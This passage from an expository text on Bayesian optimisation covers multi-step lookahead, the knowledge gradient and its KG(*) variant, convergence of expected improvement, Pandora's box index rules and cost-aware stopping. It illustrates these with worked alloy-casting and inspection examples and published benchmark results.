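The middle line is the one-step rule, which is therefore exact for the last query. With two queries left, the tester must work out the best last query for every result that the next one might return, and so on back to the first. Garnett writes the same recursion in terms of gains:

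αₜ(x) = α(x) + E_y[ max over x′ of αₜ₋₁(x′) ],

where α₁ = α and the scores inside the average use the data that include y. The one-step rule drops the second term. Garnett shows by induction that the full recursion gives the lowest expected loss of any policy, under the tester's own model.

Suppose any of designs A, B and C may be chosen at the end and two exact queries remain. Testing C first is worth 0.169 immediately, and testing B afterwards adds 0.029 on average. Testing B first is worth 0.025 immediately, and testing C afterwards adds 0.173 on average. Both totals are 0.198, the value of perfect information, because two queries are enough to test both uncertain designs, B and C. By the one-step rule, C is a much better first query than B, but the order makes no difference when two queries remain.

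The work grows exponentially with the number of queries planned. If a computer tries n queries at each stage and q results for each query, every extra stage multiplies the work by nq. Garnett suggests about 10 for q and thousands for n. With n = 1,000 and q = 10, planning one query takes 10⁴ evaluations, two take 10⁸ and three take 10¹². Planning all twenty castings would take 10⁸⁰.

### When no single result can change the choice

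A manufacturer can keep its present alloy, worth 0, or switch to a new one, worth 8 if it resists both corrosion and fatigue and −10 otherwise. The new alloy has a one-half probability of resisting each, independently, and each property needs a separate exact test. The manufacturer could also switch to P or Q, two minor variants of the present alloy. Each is equally likely to be worth 0.2 or −0.2, and a separate exact test for each shows which.

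If the new alloy passes the corrosion test, its expected value is still −1, so the manufacturer would keep the present alloy whatever the result. The same is true of the fatigue test. Each test therefore scores zero, while a test of P or Q scores 0.1. With two queries left, the totals are as follows.

| First query | Its own score | Expected value of the best second query | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
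| New alloy, corrosion | 0 | 2.05 | 2.05 |
| Variant P | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.15 |

If the new alloy passes the corrosion test, the fatigue test is worth 4. If it fails, the manufacturer can still use the last query on P. The one-step rule tests P first and gets less than a tenth of the available value, although the queries are free.

More queries do not always help the one-step rule. If the manufacturer's beliefs about P and Q were normally distributed and the tests of them had normal noise, the scores for testing P and Q would shrink with each test but never reach zero. The rule would then keep testing these variants and never test the new alloy. Without P and Q, every score would be zero, and the rule would give no reason to prefer a corrosion test to repeating a test of something already settled.

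### Repeated queries with rising returns

With normally distributed results a score is hardly ever exactly zero, but it can be negligible. Suppose castings have a noise standard deviation of 30 megapascals, and the manufacturer knows that recipe 40 has a strength of exactly 510. Its belief about recipe 42 has mean 500 and standard deviation 10. The average of k castings has noise variance s²/k, so we can value k castings together by using the KG formula with the slope

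bₖ = σ² / √( σ² + s²/k ).

| Castings of recipe 42 | Value of them all (megapascals) | Average per casting |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0007 | 0.0007 |
| 2 | 0.014 | 0.007 |
| 5 | 0.117 | 0.023 |
| 9 | 0.251 | 0.028 |
| 20 | 0.462 | 0.023 |

The second casting adds about nineteen times as much as the first. One noisy reading could hardly put recipe 42 ahead of recipe 40, but the average of nine readings could. The total value follows an S-shaped curve as the number of castings increases, steepening before it flattens.

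Whitmeyer (2024), in *Call the Dentist! A (Con-)Cavity in the Value of Information*, traces the observation to Roy Radner and Joseph Stiglitz, who pointed out in 1984 that information need not have diminishing returns. He finds that whether returns diminish depends on how one measures the amount of information. One natural measure makes the value of information concave in every decision problem, while another almost never does. Whether returns diminish also depends on the loss. If the manufacturer only had to estimate the strength of recipe 42 under squared error, the first casting would lower the expected loss by 10, the second by 8.2, and each later one by less. Bikhchandani and Mamer (2013), in *Decreasing Marginal Value of Information Under Symmetric Loss*, hold that any useful result about diminishing returns has to restrict the decision problem, and they work with a quadratic loss.

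*Paradoxes in Learning and the Marginal Value of Information* (Frazier and Powell, 2010) studies the S-curve for choosing the best of several designs. It shows that the value of information is "eventually concave", meaning that returns diminish once every design has had enough measurements. Before that point, a tester with many identical designs often does better by ignoring some of them completely. Suppose there are twenty recipes like recipe 42, with independent beliefs, and the manufacturer divides twenty castings equally among some of them.

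| Recipes cast | Castings of each | Expected gain over recipe 40 (megapascals) |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 | 0.01 |
| 10 | 2 | 0.13 |
| 5 | 4 | 0.38 |
| 2 | 10 | 0.55 |
| 1 | 20 | 0.46 |

Casting every recipe once gains about a fortieth as much as casting two recipes ten times each. Unlike these fixed plans, the knowledge gradient chooses each casting after seeing the earlier results, so it can drop a recipe that looks weak, which is often sensible. Here, though, it would switch recipes after a single casting 63 per cent of the time, based on a reading that is mostly noise.

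Frazier and Powell's repair, called KG(*), gives each query the highest average value that any number of repeats would achieve:

KG*(x) = max over k of KG(x, k) / k.

The tester makes the query with the highest score once, then recomputes all the scores. Suppose there is also a recipe 41, with mean 510 and standard deviation 1. Casting it once is worth 0.013, and repeats only lower the average value per casting. KG therefore casts recipe 41, while KG(*) casts recipe 42, whose best average is 0.028. If nine castings remain and all go to one recipe, recipe 42 gives 0.25 and recipe 41 gives 0.04. The number of repeats should not exceed the number of queries left, so with only two castings left, the best average for recipe 42 is 0.007 and recipe 41 is the better choice.

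According to *Additional readings on optimal learning and the knowledge gradient*, a guide to Powell's papers, KG(*) gives good results when the S-curve is pronounced. *Optimal Learning for Sequential Decisions in Laboratory Experimentation* (2020) recommends KG(*) to laboratories and tests for the S-curve by checking whether KG increases when k goes from 1 to 2. That test can't be quite right, because two readings are never worth less than one. The S-curve is present if two readings are worth more than twice as much as one.

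KG(*) evaluates only repeats of the same query. Repeating an exact corrosion test adds no information, so the average stays zero for every k, and KG(*) would test variant P, as KG does. A rule can account for the value of a corrosion test only if its calculation includes a different query afterward.

### Shortening the recursion

A tester can pretend that only two or three queries remain and solve that shorter problem exactly. Two-step lookahead selects the corrosion test, but it could fail in the same way if the new alloy had to pass three tests. Another approach, *rollout*, simulates all the remaining queries and chooses the later ones with a rule that is quick to compute. If that rule looks one step ahead, Garnett estimates the work at n²qᵗ for t queries instead of nᵗqᵗ. With the earlier figures, planning five queries then takes 10¹¹ evaluations instead of 10²⁰. Rollout tends to underestimate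 the value of a query because the simulated tester makes worse choices than an optimal one.

Looking two steps ahead also brings EI closer to KG. Suppose observations are exact and only tested designs may be chosen. After a query at x, the tester can use the last query on the design with the highest posterior mean, so that it can be chosen. The expected value of the final choice is then at least E_y[ max μ′ ], so the two-step EI of x is at least KG(x). In the smooth example, a test at distance 0.1 from the first had an EI of 0.036 and a KG of 0.22. With two queries left, its EI is at least 0.22, because the tester can learn on which side the function rises and then test a design on that side.

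*Efficient Nonmyopic Bayesian Optimization via One-Shot Multi-Step Trees* (Jiang, Karrer and colleagues, 2020) extends the one-shot method from final actions to later queries. Each imagined result of the next query gets its own second query, which has its own imagined results, and so on. The computer optimises the whole tree at once. The four-step version uses 10 imagined results for the next query, 5 for each second query and 3 for each third, so the computer has to choose 1 + 10 + 50 + 150 = 211 queries together, although the tester will make only the first.

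They also try two versions that need less computation. In the "path" version, the tree doesn't branch, because it uses only one result for each query, including the next one, and sets that result to its expected value. The other version, ENO, simulates several results for the next query. For each of them, it chooses all the remaining queries as a single batch, before any of that batch's results are known.

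### How much lookahead gained

Jiang and colleagues tested these methods on nine standard functions that earlier researchers had picked for being hard to optimise. Each search began with two random observations per variable and then made twenty queries per variable. They ran every method 100 times on each function and measured how much of the gap between the best starting observation and the true maximum each run closed. The times are for one processor core in 2020.

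| Method | Share of shortfall removed | Seconds per query |
|---|---|---|
| EI | 0.576 | 1.2 |
| Older two-step method | 0.524 | 1,949 |
| BINOCULARS | 0.677 | 25.7 |
| Two-step tree | 0.725 | 7.2 |
| Three-step tree | 0.747 | 39.5 |
| Four-step tree | 0.753 | 197.7 |
| Four-step path | 0.761 | 17.5 |
| Twelve-step ENO | 0.763 | 15.6 |

BINOCULARS, an earlier method by some of the same researchers, chooses a batch of twelve queries and then makes one of them. The comparison did not include KG, so we can't tell from the table how much of the gain a better one-step rule would have achieved.

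About 70 per cent of the two-step tree's advantage over EI comes from two of the nine functions, Shekel 5 and Shekel 7, where EI removed only about 35 per cent of the shortfall and the tree about 83 per cent. On the other seven, EI removed 64 per cent on average and the tree 70 per cent. That is still an improvement, and the tree's six extra seconds per query hardly matter if each query takes a day.

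The older two-step method, by Jian Wu and Peter Frazier, tries to optimise the same score as the two-step tree, but it did worse than EI on average and took over half an hour per query. Good lookahead therefore depends heavily on how well the computer optimises the score. The path version's results also suggest this. It plans for only one possible future, but it did at least as well as the full four-step tree in less than a tenth of the time, perhaps because its score is much easier to optimise.

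On one function, Eggholder, all three trees did worse than EI. EI removed 0.627 of the shortfall, while the two-, three- and four-step trees removed 0.478, 0.536 and 0.577. On average over all nine functions, going beyond three steps added little. Jiang and colleagues don't know whether their optimiser was failing on the larger trees or whether longer plans rely too much on a model that is wrong. None of the nine functions came from the Gaussian process that the searches assumed. Running the same methods on functions drawn from that model would help separate the two explanations.

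For example, suppose that, unknown to the manufacturer, any version of the new alloy that resists corrosion is brittle and fails the fatigue test. Two-step lookahead still begins with the corrosion test. Half the time the alloy passes, and the manufacturer wastes the last query on the fatigue test. Otherwise the manufacturer tests P. The average gain is 0.05, compared with 0.15 for the one-step rule, which never tests the new alloy. A plan for several queries relies on the model's predictions about results that depend on one another, so an error in any one prediction can spoil the plan.

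### Why the knowledge gradient finds the best design eventually

One-step rules can still work well over many queries, and part of the reason follows from the generalised entropy. Let Hₜ be the expected simple regret after t queries. It is never negative, and a query at xₜ lowers it on average by the score α(xₜ). Mathematicians call a quantity that never rises on average a *supermartingale*. Adding up the expected falls gives

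Σₜ E[ α(xₜ) ] ≤ H₀.

For designs A, B and C, H₀ is 0.198, so at most 19 queries can have an expected score of 0.01 or more. In a long search, the scores of the chosen queries must shrink towards zero. The one-step rule always chooses the query with the highest score, so the scores of all the other queries shrink too.

The remaining step is to show that nothing useful is left to learn when no single query has any value. This is true for normal beliefs, because KG is zero only if a query would move every mean by the same amount. It is false for the new alloy, whose two tests have value only when done together. In 2019, Julien Bect, François Bachoc and David Ginsbourger turned the supermartingale argument into a general convergence proof that covers both KG and EI for Gaussian processes.

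Frazier, Powell and Dayanik had already proved that, for finitely many designs with correlated normal beliefs, KG finds the best design as the number of queries grows without limit. In their proof, each measurement of a design reduces the value of measuring it again, until KG selects another. *Additional readings on optimal learning and the knowledge gradient* describes KG as the only stationary policy (one that ignores how many queries remain) that is optimal both for one query and in this limit. Optimality in the limit is a weak guarantee on its own, since measuring every design in rotation would also eventually find the best one.

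How a rule divides its queries says more about its speed. Suppose the beliefs are independent, the noise variance s² is the same everywhere, and design i falls short of the best by gᵢ. After nᵢ readings, the standard deviation of the belief about design i is about s/√nᵢ, but one more reading would move its mean by only about s/nᵢ. EI that scores the true value f(x) uses the larger figure, and KG uses the smaller one. Both scores fall roughly as exp(−c²/2), where c is the gap divided by that figure. Over time each rule evens out its scores, which gives

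nᵢ proportional to 1/gᵢ² under EI,

nᵢ proportional to 1/gᵢ under KG.

KG makes the best use of one last query, but it is not necessarily the fastest at finding the best design over thousands of queries. If two inferior designs fall short of the best by 10 and 20, EI measures the closer one four times as often as the other, and KG only twice as often. The 4-to-1 split is close to ideal because it makes the two designs about equally likely to be mistaken for the best, whereas KG measures the worse design too often. Ilya Ryzhov proved in 2016 that, with known noise, some versions of EI divide their samples in essentially the same way as optimal computing budget allocation, a standard near-optimal method.

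### Rates for EI, and how it can fail

*Convergence properties of the expected improvement algorithm* (2007) deals with EI for exact observations of a Gaussian process with zero mean and known covariance. It identifies a serious gap in the proof of a much more general result that Mockus published in 1989. According to Bull's *Convergence rates of efficient global optimization algorithms* (2011), the 2007 paper showed that EI converges to the optimum in this setting, provided that the functions are not infinitely smooth.

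Bull adds the speed. He considers functions that are at least as smooth as the model's posterior mean and asks how large the shortfall can be in the worst case after n exact queries. Let d be the number of variables and ν the smoothness that the model assumes, where a larger ν means smoother functions. No method can guarantee a shortfall that shrinks faster than n^(−ν/d). If the tester fixes the model in advance, EI guarantees at least

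n^(−ν/d) if ν ≤ 1, and n^(−1/d) if ν > 1,

apart from logarithmic factors. With two variables and ν = 2.5, cutting the bound for EI to a tenth takes 100 times as many queries, compared with about 6 times as many for the best possible rate.

Most testers estimate the model's parameters from the data as they go, and Bull proves that EI may then never find the optimum. The standard estimate of the function's overall variance is a sum of squares divided by n. For the functions he considers, the sum of squares has an upper limit, so the estimate goes to zero as n grows. The model then predicts that the function is almost flat between observations, and a tester using EI stops exploring. His counterexamples are smooth functions with flat stretches and a hidden optimum. The Gaussian process gives such functions probability zero, but a person might well want to optimise one.

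Leaving out the division by n restores convergence at the same rates as before. Bull also proposes making a fixed fraction of the queries at random, which brings EI close to the best possible rate for every finite ν, even with the standard estimate. Software that refits the model after each query would be safer with either change.

These rates are more a safeguard against failure than a reason to choose EI, because spreading all the queries evenly in advance and then interpolating would also achieve the best possible rate. Bull expects any good adaptive method to beat that plan in practice. The rates also assume exact observations. *On the convergence rate of noisy Bayesian Optimization with Expected Improvement* (Petra, 2025) describes clear gaps in the theory of EI, which mostly concerns either its behaviour in the limit or its cumulative regret.

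### Guarantees for a limited number of queries

A convergence theorem is of little use to someone with only twenty castings. *Finite-time Analysis for the Knowledge-Gradient Policy* (2016) gives a bound for KG after any number of queries if the value of information is *submodular*, meaning that a query never adds more value after other queries than before them. The paper shows that this condition holds with two designs. Recipes 40 and 42 violate it, so it can't hold for every pair, but it does hold for independent normal beliefs with equal means. The condition therefore excludes exactly the problems where looking only one step ahead is dangerous.

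For Gaussian processes, Takeno (2026), in *Towards Regret Guarantees for One-Step Lookahead Bayesian Optimization*, still lists a finite-sample analysis of KG as an open problem. He proves a guarantee for a different one-step rule, which tries to reduce the uncertainty at the unknown location x* of the maximum. The next query is the x that minimises

E[ σ′(x*) ] − c σ(x),

where σ′ is the standard deviation after a query at x, and the average is over the present beliefs about x*. The computer draws possible functions from the posterior, finds the maximum of each, and averages σ′ over those locations. It does not need to imagine any results, because σ′ does not depend on them.

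This rule is relevant to the loss −f(a) because, if the tester finally chooses the design with the highest posterior mean, the expected simple regret is at most a slowly growing factor times the expected standard deviation at x*, plus a small remainder. Takeno proves that the regret goes to zero as the number of queries grows, and bounds it for any finite number. The proof needs the term c σ(x), which rewards queries at uncertain designs, so it does not cover pure one-step lookahead. It also assumes that f is a draw from a Gaussian process with a known covariance, that the noise is normal, and that the functions are smooth if the designs form a continuous range. The regret is an average over such functions, so the guarantee does not extend to a wrong model.

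*Budgeted Bayesian Bandits for Future Utilization* (Guha, 2026) compares policies with the exact solution of the recursion for n independent designs with known priors, a budget of T tests and one final choice. Finding the exact solution takes exponential time in general, although related problems such as Pandora's box, where tests have prices instead of a fixed budget, can be easier.

Guha first relaxes the constraints, so that the tester must keep to T tests and one chosen design only on average. The problem then splits into a separate plan for each design, with rules for when to test it again, choose it or give up on it. The tester carries out these plans one at a time, starting with those with the highest expected value relative to the share of the constraints they use. If the tests run out, the tester chooses the design then under test or a better one. This policy achieves at least (1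 − e⁻²)/2, or about 43 per cent, of the best possible expected value, compared with a third for the best earlier guarantee.

A second algorithm approaches 1 − 1/e, or about 63 per cent, under stronger conditions. The observations must lie between 0 and 1, each design's observations must be independent draws from one fixed but unknown distribution, and the budget must be large enough that the achievable value doesn't become too small.

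The 43 per cent guarantee also covers final scores other than the posterior mean, provided the score for choosing a design is non-negative and a further test does not raise it on average. The probability that a design exceeds a threshold qualifies, because a test leaves it unchanged on average. A cautious score that subtracts a multiple of the standard deviation from the mean does not, because each informative test reduces the penalty and so raises the score on average.

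Comparing a policy with the best possible one separates its avoidable losses from its unavoidable ones. In a version of one of Guha's examples, each of 40 designs is worth 1 with probability 1/40 and otherwise 0, and the tester can make 20 exact tests. Someone who knew every value would get 0.64 on average. The best policy tests 20 designs and, if all of them fail, picks an untested one, which gives 0.41 on average. Its regret of about 0.22 comes entirely from the small budget.

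However, the percentage depends on where the scale starts. The manufacturer can choose recipe 12, with an expected strength of 530 megapascals, without casting anything. Even that choice would satisfy the 43 per cent guarantee unless the best policy's expected strength were more than about 1,230 megapascals. The guarantee is much more useful for a search in which most designs are worth nothing, such as screening thousands of compounds for a rare one that works.

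## Paying for queries and deciding when to stop

A manufacturer with twenty free castings has no reason to leave any unused. If each casting costs money, the manufacturer must also decide whether the next one is worth buying.

Let c(x) be the price of a query at x, in the same units as the loss. If the loss is in megapascals, the manufacturer has to say how much strength it would give up to save the cost of one casting. The aim is then to minimise the loss of the final action plus all the prices paid. A query at x lowers the expected loss by α(x) and costs c(x), so its *expected net gain of sampling* is

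N(x) = α(x) − c(x).

Garnett treats stopping as one more option, whose gain is always zero. Under the one-step rule, we make the query with the highest net gain and stop when no query's value of information exceeds its cost.

Suppose each exact test of designs A, B and C costs 0.05, and any design may be chosen at the end. Testing C has a net gain of 0.169 − 0.05 = 0.119, while testing B has a net loss of 0.025, so the tester starts with C. Testing B is then worthwhile only if C's value is between about 1.12 and 1.48, close enough to B's mean of 1.3 to leave the choice in doubt. This happens 12 per cent of the time, and otherwise the tester stops after testing C.

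### Stopping too early

The casting inspector's first scan does not reduce the expected loss by itself, so the one-step rule stops immediately at any positive fee, with an expected loss of 0.200. Suppose the fee is 0.01, a hundredth of the loss from a wrong decision. A much better plan is to keep scanning until "sound" readings outnumber "flawed" ones by two, and then pass the batch, or until "flawed" readings lead by six, and then reject it. This plan takes 6.2 scans on average. Its expected total loss is 0.103 (0.041 from wrong decisions and 0.062 from fees), about half that of the one-step rule.

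No other plan does better at this fee. To find it, we can follow Blackwell and colleagues and add stopping to the options at every stage of the backward recursion. The lowest achievable total is then

W(D) = min{ H(p), min over x of ( c(x) + E_y[ W(D, y) ] ) }.

They characterised the best plan under very general assumptions about the observations and their costs. They also gave explicit solutions for the inspector's situation, where there are two actions, sampling is random, and the cost is proportional to the number of observations.

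In such problems the best plan has two cutoffs. Let W(q) be the lowest total over all plans when the probability of a flaw is q. Like H, W is concave. W(0) is zero, because an inspector who is certain that the batch is sound passes it without a scan. Suppose that passing at once, which has expected loss q, is optimal at some belief q₁, so that W(q₁) = q₁. For any smaller q, concavity gives W(q) ≥ (q/q₁) W(q₁) = q, so passing at once is optimal there too. The same argument starting from q = 1 gives a cutoff for rejecting. At a fee of 0.01 the cutoffs are about 0.05 and 0.95, and the inspector scans whenever q is between them.

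### When looking one query ahead is enough

The one-step rule can stop too early, but it never continues when stopping is better. If some query has a positive net gain, making that query and then stopping is better than stopping now, so the tester should continue, although a different query may be the best one. If no query has a positive net gain, the rule stops, even though a longer plan may still be worthwhile.

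*Monotone Stopping Rule Problems*, a chapter of an online textbook by Thomas Ferguson, gives a condition that rules this out. A problem is *monotone* if, once the one-step rule would stop, it would still stop after every possible further result. Suppose the number of queries is limited. When one query remains, the one-step rule is exact. When two remain and the rule would stop, it would also stop after any result of the next query. Continuing would therefore mean making exactly one more query, and the rule has already found that no single query is worth its cost. The same argument extends to three queries, four, and so on. Without a limit, the proof also needs a condition ensuring that a problem with a very high limit is a good approximation.

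Estimating the strength of recipe 42 under squared error is a monotone problem, because each casting lowers the expected loss by less than the one before, whatever the results. The fourth lowers it by 5.8 and the fifth by 4.9, so if a casting costs 5 in these units, the manufacturer should stop after four.

With counts, however, the one-step rule can stop too early. Ferguson's chapter considers an unknown average count, which could be the average number of pores in a casting. In one case the prior mean is 0.01, and each observation costs one millionth. The next count would lower the expected squared error by 0.99 millionths, so the one-step rule stops, and so does two-step lookahead. But it is better to take one count, and then forty more if the first is not zero. An unexpected pore would increase the uncertainty about the average, which makes further counts worth more than they cost.

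### Pandora's box

Weitzman (1979), in *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative*, found an exact solution to a search problem in which each query has a price. Pandora faces several closed boxes. Opening box i costs cᵢ and reveals a prize vᵢ, which comes from a known distribution and is independent of the other prizes. She may stop at any time and keep the best prize she has found. Weitzman's version also allows for delays and interest, which we omit here.

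To rate a closed box with price c and prize v, compare it with an open box that holds a certain prize z. Stopping gives z. Opening the closed box and then stopping gives, on average,

E[ max(v, z) ] − c = z + E[ max(v − z, 0) ] − c.

The two are equally good when

E[ max(v − z, 0) ] = c.

The left side is the expected improvement over z. It falls towards zero as z rises, so for any positive price there is exactly one solution. This solution is the prize level at which expected improvement equals the price, and it is called the box's *index*, or in Weitzman's terms its reservation price. His rule is to open the closed box with the highest index, and to stop when the best prize so far is higher than every remaining index.

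Scully and Terenin (2025), in *The Gittins Index*, give an example with two closed boxes and an open one containing 10. (John Gittins found indices of this kind for a much wider class of problems.)

| Box | Price | Prize | Expected improvement over 10, less price | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 14 with probability 1/2, otherwise 0 | 1.0 | 12 |
| 2 | 1 | 18 with probability 1/5, otherwise 0 | 0.6 | 13 |

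One-step lookahead opens box 1 first. If it finds 14, it stops, because the expected improvement from opening box 2 is then only 0.8. If it finds nothing, it opens box 2. Its expected payoff is 11.3. The index rule opens box 2 first and opens box 1 only if box 2 is empty. Its expected payoff is 11.4, which is 0.1 higher. Scully and Terenin add that the gap can be arbitrarily large in other examples.

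Weitzman proved his rule optimal by induction on the number of boxes. A shorter argument starts from the definition of a box's index z, which makes the box's price equal to the average excess of its prize v over z. Pandora's average payoff is therefore the same if she pays that excess, max(v − z, 0), instead of the fixed price. Her net payoff from the box she keeps is then the prize capped at z, min(v, z). Any other box she has opened brings her nothing and may still cost her an excess. So no plan can have a higher average payoff than the average of the highest capped prize among all the boxes.

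The index rule reaches that limit. When a prize exceeds its own box's index, it also exceeds the index of every closed box, so Pandora stops and keeps it. In the example, the capped prize is 12 or 0 for box 1 and 13 or 0 for box 2, and the open box holds 10. The highest of these three values averages 0.2 × 13 + 0.8 × (0.5 × 12 + 0.5 × 10) = 11.4. Opening box 1 first falls short by 1 when both boxes contain their prizes, which happens with probability 0.1.

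One-step lookahead can open the boxes in the wrong order here, but its rule for when to stop is correct. Xie, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-aware Stopping for Bayesian Optimization*, point out that a box's index is above the best prize so far exactly when its expected improvement over that prize is above its price, so the index rule and one-step lookahead have the same stopping rule. The problem is also monotone, since opening a box never lowers the best prize and leaves beliefs about the other boxes unchanged.

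The order of testing can matter for designs B and C as well. Suppose that only tested designs may be chosen and each exact test costs 0.05. B has the higher expected improvement, but C has the higher index, 1.96 compared with 1.48. The expected final value minus test costs is 1.406 when starting with C and 1.398 when starting with B.

### What the index rule assumes

The proof uses independence when it replaces the price with the excess. If opening one box changed beliefs about another, the second box's average excess would no longer equal its price. Weitzman thought it plausible that a box whose prize is highly correlated with others should be opened earlier, but he saw no simple rule for such cases.

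The proof also requires Pandora to open the box she keeps. If she could take a closed box, she would get its prize without paying the excess, and the limit would not hold. *Whether or not to open Pandora's box* (Doval, 2017) studies this version and finds that the opening order and stopping rule may both differ from Weitzman's. *Pandora's Problem with Nonobligatory Inspection* (2022) cites a proof that finding the best plan is NP-hard, so an efficient method for every case is very unlikely to exist.

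Part of the old rule still holds when Pandora may take a box unopened. *Pandora Box Problem with Nonobligatory Inspection* (2022) treats such a box as a free box containing its mean prize, so Pandora should never take one while another closed box has an index above that mean. At a price of 0.05, C's index of 1.96 is above B's mean of 1.3, so a tester who may choose any design should test C before choosing B untested. At a price of 0.2, slightly above the value of perfect information, that tester should choose B without testing anything, but a tester who may choose only tested designs should still pay for at least one test.

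Weitzman's rule also fails if the number of boxes Pandora may open is limited. In the example, box 1 is the better choice if she may open only one. The proof therefore does not apply to the manufacturer, who is limited to twenty castings, even if the recipes are independent. *Cost-aware Bayesian Optimization via the Pandora's Box Gittins Index* (2024) shows that an index rule is again optimal if the budget has to hold only on average, provided that every price is multiplied by a suitable constant and ties are broken suitably.

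Xie and colleagues apply the rule to Gaussian processes, where designs are correlated. The tester recomputes every index after each result and stops when no design's expected improvement exceeds the price of querying it. The tester chooses queries either by the index or by expected improvement divided by price. Xie and colleagues prove that, with either method, the expected simple regret plus the prices paid is no worse than if the tester had stopped after the first query, because every later query has an expected improvement at least equal to its price. This guarantee is weak, because a rule that stops far too early can also meet it. In their experiments, though, the stopping rule combined with either method usually matched or beat the alternatives. They add that KG needs its own stopping rule, and Frazier and Powell proposed one in 2008 that stops when KG falls below the price of a query.

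### Stopping in hyperparameter tuning

Someone tuning a neural network's hyperparameters, the settings that control how it learns, can pause the training of one configuration and continue another. Vu, Choi and colleagues (2026) studied when to end such a search in *Cost-Aware Stopping for Freeze-Thaw Bayesian Optimization*. Each query trains one of 32 configurations for one more increment, such as a pass through the data, and returns its new score. The payoff is the best score seen minus a fixed amount for each increment. The one-step rule trains the configuration with the highest expected improvement and stops when no configuration's expected improvement exceeds that amount.

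Learning curves don't always give a monotone problem. In one of their examples, the best score so far is 0, each increment has a price of 1/8, and a configuration is equally likely to score 0 after both increments or 0 after the first and 1 after the second. The first increment can't improve the best score, so the one-step rule stops. Running both increments would gain 1/2 − 2/8 = 1/4 on average.

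Vu and colleagues used recorded training runs from 59 tasks in three collections, LCBench, PD1 and ODBench. They deducted a fixed amount from the score for each increment of training, trying seven amounts from 0.01 to 1 percentage point. At 840 points where the one-step rule had stopped, they reduced the problem to three configurations with two further increments each and solved it exactly under their model. Stopping was optimal in 84 per cent of cases with the two largest deductions and in 68 per cent with the five smaller ones. These shares probably overstate how often stopping was optimal in the full problem, because removing configurations and increments can only remove reasons to continue.

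They then restored all 32 configurations and tried a policy that looks many increments ahead. According to the model, this policy beat stopping by more than the price of one increment at the four lowest prices in all three collections, but gained less at the two highest. They also ran the policy on the recorded curves, starting from a new set of stopping points. The table gives its average net gain over stopping, in percentage points of score.

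| Collection | Lowest price, model | Lowest price, recorded | Highest price, model | Highest price, recorded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LCBench | 0.93 | 0.02 | 0.01 | −0.01 |
| PD1 | 1.77 | 1.90 | 0.24 | 0.23 |
| ODBench | 4.65 | 1.29 | 0.06 | −0.04 |

Each figure is an average over only 40 stopping points, and results varied widely between tasks. Of the recorded gains in the table, only the 1.29 for ODBench was clearly above zero. Longer lookahead therefore looks useful when increments have a low cost, but on two of the three collections the model predicted much larger gains than the tester would have received.

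A more cautious policy continued past a stop only when one or two more increments were provably worth their price under the model. Over the 21 combinations of collection and price, it gained significantly in two, both at one of the two lowest prices, and lost significantly in three, all on LCBench. The proofs were sound, but on LCBench the model overstated the value of further training. The one-step rule also did better on average when the model used one configuration's learning curve to help predict the others.

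The small gains at high prices do not prove that stopping was nearly optimal, since some other policy might gain more. Vu and colleagues therefore calculated upper bounds on what any policy could gain under the model. At the two highest prices the bounds ranged from 1.9 to 27, which is uninformative because scores lie between 0 and 1. Most of the excess comes from a term that adapts the bound from normal distributions to scores with fixed limits. Without that term the bounds would be between 0.019 and 0.076, still well above the prices of 0.005 and 0.01. It is still unknown how much the one-step rule loses at high prices when all 32 configurations are available.
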